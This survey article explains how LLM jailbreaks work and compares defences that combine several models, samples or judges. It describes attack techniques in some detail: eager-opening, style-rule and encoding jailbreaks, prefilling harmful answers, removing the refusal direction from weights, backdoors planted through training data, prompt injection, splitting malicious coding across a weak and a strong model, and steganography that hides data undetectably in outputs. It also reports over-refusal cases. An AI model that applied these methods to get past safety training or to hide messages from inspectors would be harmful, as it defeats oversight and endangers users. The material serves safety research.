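# Jailbreaks, harmful outputs and the defences that combine several models or samples

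## How a language model answers, and where several can be combined

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write their answers. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as those for working malware, but people have found many inputs that get the models to answer anyway. Such an input is called a jailbreak.

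Other harmful outputs involve no refusal because nothing about them looks wrong. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe two examples in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*: a long program with a planted security hole, and an ordinary-looking picture of a horse that encodes a credit card number. They argue from earlier impossibility proofs that nobody can reliably find the hole or the number by inspecting the finished output.

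An unsafe output, of either kind, is any answer in a set U that a system should not produce, whether or not anyone can list or recognise the members of U. A model's risk on a given prompt is p(U), the probability that its answer is in U. Researchers have tried to lower this risk by combining several answers to one prompt, the probabilities of several models, or the verdicts of several judges. They hope that when one fails, most of the others will not fail in the same way.

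### From tokens to answers

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take four or five. Given the text so far, the model computes a score f(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v | text so far) = exp(f(v)) / Σ exp(f(w)), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary.

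The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

A separate rule picks each token from the model's probabilities, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, list the usual ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random among the k most probable, and nucleus sampling among the smallest group whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. The temperature T divides every score before the softmax. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran all 21 models in their safety audit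 at temperature 0 so that others could repeat the results, but this shows only one answer per prompt and hides the less probable ones.

At higher temperatures, a model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. Xu, Jiang and their co-authors show the first-token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, under an optimised attack. "Sure" is by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", the usual openings of a refusal, are still among the most likely. Refusal is therefore better described by a probability for each prompt than by a yes or no. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies this approach to the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set, starting from the weak assumption that most prompts have a refusal probability close to 0 or close to 1.

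The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each taken given the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, and 200 tokens at 0.9 each give about 7 in ten billion. Two long answers therefore almost never match word for word, even when the same model writes both. A vote among answers has to be on some property of them, such as whether each one is a refusal.

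The same multiplication works on text the model didn't write, so an operator can give model B an answer from model A and compute the probability that B would have written it. A commercial interface may let users sample answers but not compute the probability of a given answer. The risk p(U) is the sum of p(y) over every answer y in U. Nobody can compute that sum when U is unknown, but it can still be possible to prove an upper bound on it.

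### Safety training and refusal

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost anything, and Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *SMOOTHLLM* that such text includes hate speech, malware and false information. Developers therefore train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the answers that this second model scores highly more likely. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model does much of the labelling by criticising and ranking answers according to a written list of principles. Among other things, the trained model learns to refuse, which means giving a short answer that declines the request. The training shifts probability from harmful answers to refusals but usually does not eliminate the harmful answers,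 and a successful jailbreak shifts probability back to them.

Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas give the example of Llama 2's response to "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program. The model declined to explain how to harm any living being, "including a Python process".

### Scoring a defence

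Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that end in an unsafe answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and an attacker makes ten independent attempts per request, the rate is 10% by attempts but about 65% by requests.

A judge decides which answers count as unsafe. It may be a keyword list, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adopts a definition in which the judge compares the answer with the original harmful request, not with the jailbreak prompt, whose wording may disguise the attacker's aim.

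Keyword judges look for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count every other answer as a success for the attacker. *SafeDecoding* reports results from a keyword judge alongside harm ratings by GPT-4, from 1 (no harm) to 5. In one test, on Llama 2 with a defence that splits the prompt into unusual tokens, an attack had a 40% success rate by keywords but an average harm rating of 1.16. For the average to be that low, more than half of the supposed successes must have been rated 1.

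Language models used as judges can also disagree with each other. Al Hasan and Biswas had two of them label the same answers. Across models, the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. One judge put the harmful compliance of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11%, the other at 1.12%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge is named.

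Even with a perfect judge, a low attack success rate proves little by itself, because a system that refuses everything scores zero. Robey and colleagues describe never generating output as a trivial defence, and a method that always abstains from answering counts as perfectly safe in the mathematics of Kalai and colleagues. So a defence also needs to be scored on harmless requests.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on six open models, measuring how well each blocked harmful requests and how often it led the model to refuse harmless ones. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was the best at blocking harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the model's acceptance of plainly harmful requests from 28% to 1%. But it also raised outright refusals from 0.4% to 80.8% on XSTest's harmless questions, which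 contain alarming words, and from 2.0% to 67.7% on everyday requests.

Models that refuse more are not reliably safer. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one test set but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

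The choice of harmless prompts can also make a defence look better than it is. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two defences that refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, yet raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. Other defences can do worse on everyday requests than on XSTest. A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it led to outright refusal of about 43 to 45% of everyday requests, compared with 12 to 20% on XSTest. They still recommend it as a default for general-purpose assistants because it doesn't reduce accuracy on exam-style benchmarks, but the refusal rates make that advice hard to accept.

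### What attackers and defenders can reach

A black-box attacker can only send prompts to the model and read its answers. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate how a change in the prompt would shift the probability of a harmful answer. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama or Qwen. The two kinds of access are not fully separate, because a black-box attacker may develop an attack on a surrogate model and then send it to the real target, as Xu and colleagues note in their survey.

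Defenders also differ in how much access they have to the model. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet can change its inputs and filter its outputs, while the developer can also read every probability and retrain the model. Defences that combine samples, models or judges run in the software around a model, so they apply only when people use the model through that software. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them.

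### Four places to combine

One JailbreakBench request is for instructions on how to tamper with voting machines. Suppose an attacker has wrapped it in a jailbreak that works on a chatbot's model. The chatbot's operator can combine several models or samples at four points between receiving the prompt and delivering an answer.

| Place | What the operator combines | Access needed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
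| Prompt | Answers to N altered copies | Sending prompts and reading answers | N answers, plus a judgement of each |
| Next token | Probability lists of k models | All next-token probabilities, and a shared vocabulary | k models running in step while the mixing lasts |
| Whole answer | Probabilities that k models give one finished answer | Sampling, and evaluating any given answer | Up to R samples and R × k evaluations in R rounds |
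| Verdict | Labels from m judges | The text of the answer | One answer, plus m judge calls |

At the prompt, the operator makes several copies of the attacker's text, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects an answer to every copy. If most of the answers refuse to discuss voting machines, the user gets a refusal. This method is called smoothing, and SmoothLLM is the best-known example. It works even with a rented closed model, but Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM increased response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B.

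As a model writes its answer, the operator can mix its next-token probabilities with those of another model. Suppose the attacked model gives "Sure" 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05, while a more cautious model gives them 0.10 and 0.85. A plain average gives "Sure" 0.50 and "Sorry" 0.45, so compliance goes from nearly certain to about as likely as refusal. Averaging requires a shared vocabulary, which unrelated models usually lack. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, describe this as a substantial obstacle and review ways round it, such as merging the vocabularies. Running two models of equal size for the whole answer roughly doubles the computation. SafeDecoding, which pairs a model with a more cautious version of itself, mixes only the first two tokens, and Xu and colleagues measured 3% more time per token on Llama 2 and 7% more on Vicuna.

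When models are combined over whole answers, one model finishes its text before the others evaluate it. In consensus sampling, the operator draws an answer from one of the models, evaluates its probability under all of them, and releases it only in proportion to the probability that several of them give it. If the answer is not released, the operator draws again, and abstains after R failed rounds. With three models and five rounds, this requires at most five sampled answers and fifteen evaluations. Evaluating an answer is much quicker than writing it, because the model can process all the existing tokens in one pass. Different vocabularies are less of a hindrance here, since each model can split the finished text into its own tokens. The resulting probabilities are approximate, because a text can often be split in more than one way and the probability of a single split understates that of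 the text.

The last place to combine models is the verdict, where one judge or a committee labels the complete voting-machine answer safe or unsafe before the user receives it. Judges need only the text, so this also works with a closed model. Most of the extra work is reading, because a verdict is short. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model built for such checks, greatly increased input tokens but added almost no output tokens. Xu and colleagues report in *SafeDecoding* that having a model check its own answer raises the time per token to 1.18 times the undefended figure on Vicuna and 1.45 times on Llama 2.

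A judge can find instructions for tampering with a voting machine by reading the text, but can't see the card number hidden in the picture of the horse, and adding more judges of the finished picture would not help. Kalai and colleagues could distinguish the picture by comparing probabilities, because the model that made it gave it a much higher probability than the ordinary models did.

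## What counts as an unsafe output

If a model can give only four answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, and the last two form the set U of unsafe answers, its risk p(U) on that prompt is 0.03. Kalai and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for consensus sampling that holds for every possible U at once, so an operator can use the method without listing the unsafe answers. But anyone measuring a system's safety still has to decide which answers belong in U.

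An answer is either in the unsafe set or not, so an insult counts as much as working plans for a weapon. Kalai and colleagues use sets for simplicity, but mention that they could instead give each answer a score h(y) for how bad it is and take the average score as the risk. If the answer with probability 0.01 scores 1 and the one with probability 0.02 scores 0.1, the risk is 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.012.

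Unsafe answers differ in what a checker must know to recognise them. Some, such as threats or racist abuse, are obviously harmful. Others give practical help with severe harm, such as building a weapon or launching a cyberattack, and it takes an expert to tell whether the help would work. An answer may also reproduce text that someone else owns or that should have stayed private. The hardest to catch are answers that look harmless but contain a hidden message or code with a deliberate flaw.

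### Content that a reader can recognise

For recognisable content, testers use lists of hazard categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a list that MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, drew up as a common standard for chatbots. The list has twelve categories in three groups.

| Group | Categories | What the group has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons | Can lead to bodily harm to the user or to others |
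| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, including hacking and fraud; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property | Unlikely to injure anyone, but can lead to crime or other harm |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice (financial, medical, legal, electoral) | Harmful in some products and acceptable in others |

For most of the crime categories, an answer may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. An answer may demean people for their profession or politics, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. An answer counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. Characters in a story may say things that the chatbot may not, so a fictional bank robber can encourage his accomplice.

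Labellers judge the answer and use the prompt only for context. They must ignore their own views and, where a case is truly ambiguous, assume that the user means well. U depends on the product as well as the text, because an operator can switch off the contextual categories. Erotic writing, for example, may be a feature of one product and a serious fault in another aimed at children.

MLCommons labellers check whether a response gives specialised advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is accurate. A wrong medicine dose therefore passes if it comes with a warning to consult a doctor, and a correct dose fails without one. This means MLCommons doesn't need to hire doctors and lawyers as labellers, but the check leaves out much of what makes medical advice dangerous.

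Ghosh and colleagues write that they did not develop the list to assess the risk of actual harm. They use "risk" to mean a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be, which is broader than p(U). The test uses two sets of prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per category. The prompts represent two imagined users, one who asks outright and one who knows a little about safety measures and offers a misleading excuse. Neither is an expert attacker, so a good grade is only weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

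### Practical help with severe harm

A medical student or a poisoner might ask a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body. Under the rules that Ghosh and colleagues set out, the chatbot may give information that is generic, high-level and too indirect to act on, as a search engine would. It may not go beyond common knowledge in ways that enable a crime, whether by giving obscure or classified facts or by assembling a plan of action from facts anyone could look up. It may therefore explain how the agents disrupt signals between nerves and muscles, but it may not give a plan for producing them, even if every step can be found in a library.

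The allowance for common knowledge no longer applies when the user shows malicious intent. The same paragraph about nerve agents can therefore be acceptable after one prompt and unacceptable after another, so U, the set of unsafe outputs, has to be defined separately for each prompt. The mathematics of Kalai and colleagues can handle this because they fix the prompt first. But a student and a poisoner may type the same words, in which case the same U applies to both. Whoever writes the policy has to decide how much help to withhold from the student to keep it from the poisoner.

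A jailbroken answer can also be wrong. If a model confidently gives instructions for a weapon that would never work, they do not materially help anyone, so they fall outside U if it is defined by practical help. They may well fall inside U under the wording of *AILuminate*, because an answer that fails to enable a crime can still encourage or endorse one. Counting such answers helps a developer measure how often refusal training fails, but it overstates the danger to everyone else.

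Counting every non-refusal as unsafe can give a much higher rate than counting only outputs that complete the harmful task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw, and counted a success only if the program did its job and also contained the flaw. Most of the five weaker open models nearly always produced a program, so a judge that only looked for refusals would have scored those models as almost completely unsafe. But the most successful of the five, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded on 25.3% of the tasks from a single prompt, and Llama 2 70B on 2.0%.

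Checking whether harmful instructions or code would work is expensive. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 label their 12,000 programs because paying security experts to do it would have cost far too much, and they name this as one of the main limitations of the experiment. For weapons, a judge would have to know enough chemistry or biology to spot a missing step.

### Protected and private text

A paragraph copied from a novel looks like any other, so a checker needs the novel to recognise it. It also needs information about who owns the rights and whether the use is lawful. Ghosh and colleagues define this category the most vaguely of their twelve, treating an answer as unacceptable if it may violate someone's intellectual property rights.

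Their privacy category covers sensitive, non-public information that could undermine a person's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, a password or a card number. Whether an output belongs in this category also depends on facts outside the text. A card number exposes someone if it is their real number, but not if the model made it up. A company can search its model's answers for the card numbers in its own records, but this works only if the numbers appear in plain text.

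### Messages that inspection cannot find

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in content that looks innocent. For an experiment with images, Kalai and colleagues wrote 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and made up a 20-digit card number for each. They used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that produces an image token by token, as a language model produces text. A modified sampling program hid the number, written as 67 bits, in the choice of tokens. With the secret key, a decoder recovered the complete number from all 150 images, none of which looked unusual.

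In this case, U is exactly the set of images that the decoder turns into that card number. If the decoder reads random bits from ordinary images, an ordinary model produces an image in U with a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁷, or less than one in a hundred billion billion. But nobody without the key can tell which images are in U.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) shows how a sender can hide a message without changing the probability of any output. Suppose a model's next token is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2, and the sender wants to pass on one bit. The sender first encrypts the bit with a random key shared with the receiver, so that to everyone else it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the encrypted bit is 0, the sender picks A. If it is 1, the sender picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.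 The overall probability of A is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the probability of B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as in the unmodified model.

A receiver who sees B knows that the encrypted bit was 1, but seeing A only raises the chance of a 0 from 50% to 62.5%. The sender therefore spreads the message over many tokens, so that the receiver can be nearly certain of every bit.

Mathematicians call such a matching of two sets of probabilities a coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a hiding method leaves the output probabilities exactly unchanged if and only if it uses a coupling. They also prove that, among these methods, the one whose coupling has the least entropy, or randomness, carries the most information. When the probabilities are identical with and without a message, no statistical test of the output can do better than guessing, even if the inspector has unlimited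 computing power and full knowledge of the model. In experiments with GPT-2 and with models for speech and images, the measured difference between the probabilities with and without a message was about the size of rounding errors, while three earlier methods left differences many orders of magnitude larger.

The proof assumes that sender and receiver already share a secret key and that both know the model's exact probabilities, so in practice the receiver needs the same model and the same prompt. It also assumes that the inspector can look at the output but not alter it. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the receiver sometimes decodes wrong bits, and that for a vocabulary of |V| tokens the computation grows as |V| log |V|, which makes the method too slow to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary.

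Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, drops the requirement that the receiver know the prompt or the probabilities. An ordinary sampling program uses a random number to choose each token. Zamir's program starts an answer this way, then replaces the random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient program can distinguish from real randomness without the key. The function's inputs include the current bit of the message. The receiver computes the numbers for a 0 and for a 1, scores how well each set fits the text, and goes on to the next bit once one score is high enough. In his example, Llama 2 writes an email that a student means to send anonymously, asking a professor for an easy exam, and the wording encodes the initials OZ.

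Zamir proves that no efficient test can distinguish the altered program from the original without the key, even if the tester chooses many prompts to try. This guarantee is weaker than Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' because it depends on pseudorandom functions being as secure as cryptographers believe. The answer must also contain enough randomness, spread fairly evenly through the text. No message can be hidden if the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, and a long email can hide a much longer message than a yes or no.

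An operator may be able to destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Zamir says his method is not very robust to edits, so paraphrasing every answer would probably erase the message. Kalai and colleagues accept that paraphrasing often works, but they cite newer techniques that survive it. They also cite proofs that a message can be part of a text's meaning, so that removing it would change what the text says.

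*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (ICML 2026) describes a bank or hospital that believes it is safe because it runs a downloaded open model on its own servers, cut off from the internet. If an attacker fine-tuned the model beforehand, the model can hide private data in ordinary-looking text that only the attacker knows how to decode. The two proofs do not fully cover this case, because in both methods a separate program chooses the tokens. Neither proof shows that training alone could make a model hide messages equally well.

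### Flaws planted in code

For the program with a security hole, Kalai and colleagues rely on a result from Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987), which defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly in an altered form. Cohen supposes that there is a perfect detector D, which correctly classifies any program as a virus or not. A programmer could then write a program that runs D on its own code. If D's result is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the result is "not a virus", the program infects others, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector can exist.

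The argument applies only to a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong about any program, so it doesn't rule out detectors that make some mistakes. Cohen notes that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, and he considers accepting some false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise concludes that perfect detection is impossible but that defenders can still look for methods that work well in practice.

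Cohen's proof supports the code example less well than the steganography results support the picture of the horse. Kalai and colleagues cite it for security vulnerabilities in general, but it concerns viruses, and it shows only that every detector fails on some program, which does not mean that any single flaw would escape all detectors. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include trigger-based behaviour in their review of undecidable problems, which is closer to a planted flaw that stays inactive until it receives a certain input. This, too, rules out only a perfect detector. A cautious company could still reject every program that its checkers cannot verify, though it would also reject many harmless ones.

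### Harmless answers that add up

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the weaker open models accepted requests to write flawed programs but usually lacked the skill, while the stronger Claude 3 models could write them but nearly always refused. An attacker can combine the two by asking the strong model for a correct and secure program, which it has no reason to refuse, and then having the weak model edit in the flaw.

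The test had 300 cases, made up of 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2.0% of cases from a single prompt and in 3.3% when it carried out both steps itself, so splitting the task was not enough. When Opus wrote the program and Llama 2 70B added the flaw, they succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Mistral 7B went from 24.3% to 49.7% with the same help. The weak model still needs some ability, since Llama 2 13B reached only 4.0%.

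Jones and colleagues also had a weak model divide up the task without a human. It generated related harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. They report that combinations also beat single models on hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. The models are from 2024 and the percentages are out of date, but the argument does not depend on them.

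The weak model produced the finished program, which is in U. The strong model contributed only secure code of a kind that programmers routinely request. Including such code in U would mean forbidding the model to help with programming. The strong model's p(U) was therefore practically zero, yet it supplied what the attacker was missing. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse, and that developers should test new models in combination with those that attackers could already use.

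One way to fix the definition is to let U contain whole conversations instead of single answers. A provider could then classify ten individually harmless questions as unsafe if together they amount to a plan. This would help only when one provider sees all ten, because if the user puts five questions to one company's model and five to another's, neither company has the conversation that belongs in U. The *AILuminate* test scores one prompt and one answer at a time and leaves longer dialogues to later releases.

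Other harms can't be seen in any single answer. Kalai and colleagues mention social harms that appear as differences between groups. Suppose a model writes warm job references for 80% of male applicants and 60% of equally good female applicants. Each letter is acceptable on its own, since some applicants deserve a lukewarm reference. The harm is the gap between the two probabilities, which an employer could find only by comparing many letters.

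Very short hidden messages pose a similar problem. An ordinary model produces a given m-bit message by chance with probability about 2⁻ᵐ, so it produces a given one-bit message about half the time. If U contained every image that decodes to a 1, about half of an ordinary model's images would count as unsafe. A single bit can still matter, for instance if it tells an outsider whether a company is about to be sold. The bit is a leak because it matches the secret, which can't be determined from the image alone.

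Finally, the definition excludes the harm of withholding an answer. Abstention always counts as safe, so a system that returns nothing to someone describing overdose symptoms has a risk of zero on that prompt.

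## How jailbreaks work

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe a jailbreak as an attacker replacing a prompt P, which the model would refuse, with a modified prompt P′. The jailbreak works if the reply to P′ answers P. Wei and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, so their success rates include useless instructions.

### What is not a jailbreak

Sometimes a model answers a harmful request without any attack. When Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 unchanged, it answered one of them. In 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested four unnamed models. According to Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, all four answered at least a few harmful questions without an attack, and 98 to 100% of harmful questions under simple attacks. Any user may encounter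 the failures that need no attack, and a developer can find them by asking the model harmful questions.

In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in a web page, an email or other text that the model will read during a task, and the model follows them. The attacker may ask for something that safety training doesn't forbid, such as forwarding a message, so the model can follow the instructions without breaking any rule about harmful content.

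A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training and set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, planted one in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 200 training examples. Half showed the model refusing harmful requests, and the other half showed it complying when the trigger was present. Afterwards the model answered 7.6% of harmful test requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. The original model answered 1.5%, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a model only somewhat less safe than the original.

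An attacker can also plant a backdoor by adding documents to the data a developer collects for training. In October 2025, AISI reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested this may be easier than researchers had believed. Jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. When an operator combines two models, ordinary safety training may have left the same weakness in both, but they share a backdoor only if someone planted it in each.

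### Competing aims and uneven coverage

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is that developers train a model towards objectives that can conflict. The model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can't refuse without doing badly at one of the other two objectives.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tests the theory that jailbreaks exploit conflicts between a model's training objectives by comparing attacks with near-copies of them. One attack tells the model to begin its answer in an eager tone, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. It succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, while a version with a neutral greeting succeeded on 6%. Another attack sets style rules that a typical refusal would break. It succeeded on 25%, while a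 version with the rules reversed never succeeded. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the first amounts to seven requests against two.

The second reason is that safety training is narrower than the rest of a model's training. A model learns from internet text to read many languages, codes and formats, but its developer may have taught it to refuse mainly in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. When they put the harmful requests into a standard computer encoding, the attack worked better on the more capable model. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear because it couldn't read the encoding.

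Combining techniques made the attacks stronger. On Claude v1.3, the eager opening succeeded on none of the requests, the rules of style on 16% and the encoding on 38%, while an attack that used all three succeeded on 66%. Trying the three separately would have worked at least once on about 48% of requests if their successes were independent. On GPT-4, the combined attack succeeded on 56%, slightly below the 61% that the same calculation gives, so combining techniques did not always work better than trying them separately.

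The strongest combination of attacks succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4. It also succeeded on 93% of 317 requests that Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing the attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but at least one of the other attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that training against particular attacks is not enough, and that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself.

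OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their training data, so Wei and colleagues could only infer what the safety training had left out. Later researchers still use the two explanations but have not established whether they are correct. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalisation and hypothesises that a model can resist several techniques individually but still fail when they are combined.

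### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues studied where in an answer safety training has its effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a public test set. The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

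To see whether trained models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models token by token along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

If the trained model gives two possible first tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 1.99. If the probabilities at a later token are 0.6 and 0.4 for the trained model and 0.5 and 0.5 for the base model, the divergence is about 0.02. In both the Llama and the Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest.

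Training that only makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer leaves a weakness. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one multiplied by the probability that it then finishes. If these are 0.9 and 0.5 for the base model, the risk is 0.45. Cutting the first probability to 0.001 reduces the risk to 0.0005, but anything that gets the model past the opening raises it to 0.5.

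Some interfaces let a user write the beginning of the model's answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40. Xu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their survey because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods produce the shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer. Training therefore gives it almost no practice in stopping partway through one.

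To test whether jailbreaks work because refusal depends too heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They included ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. When attackers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, their success rate fell from 42.1% before the training to 2.8% after it. The success rate of an attack that varies the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. For optimised strings appended to requests, the rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set but only from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Since those strings still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, shallow refusal can explain only part of their success.

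*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserts the markers for the start of an assistant's turn partway through an answer and examines the model's internal state at those markers. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart there, and more so further into the answer. The model's refusals may therefore be shallow even though the information needed to refuse is still present much later in the answer.

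*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it cites the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues for this. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it responds. The effect of training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, instead of falling on the opening words of a refusal.

### Refusal inside the model

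A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether some pattern in these numbers controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations.

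If each activation had only two numbers, and the refusal direction were (1, 0), then removing that direction from the activation (3, 4) would leave (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before the change, and refused far fewer after it. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

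Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them to remove the direction permanently. On the 159 requests of HarmBench, another public test set, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 7.0% before this change and 79.2% after it. Llama-2 7B, after the same change, gave harmful answers to 22.6% with its standard system prompt (the text that an operator places before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. This report does not count changing the weights as a jailbreak, because the attacker alters the model rather than its input. But Arditi and colleagues also found that jailbreaks using optimised strings suppress the same direction.

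Researchers have since disputed that only one direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. A developer could therefore, in principle, detect the harmful request from the model's activations even when the model doesn't refuse.

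*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to the directions for refusing tasks the model cannot do. Pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. The practical finding of 2024 still partly holds, because a common core seems to govern whether a model refuses, while the rest affects how it refuses.

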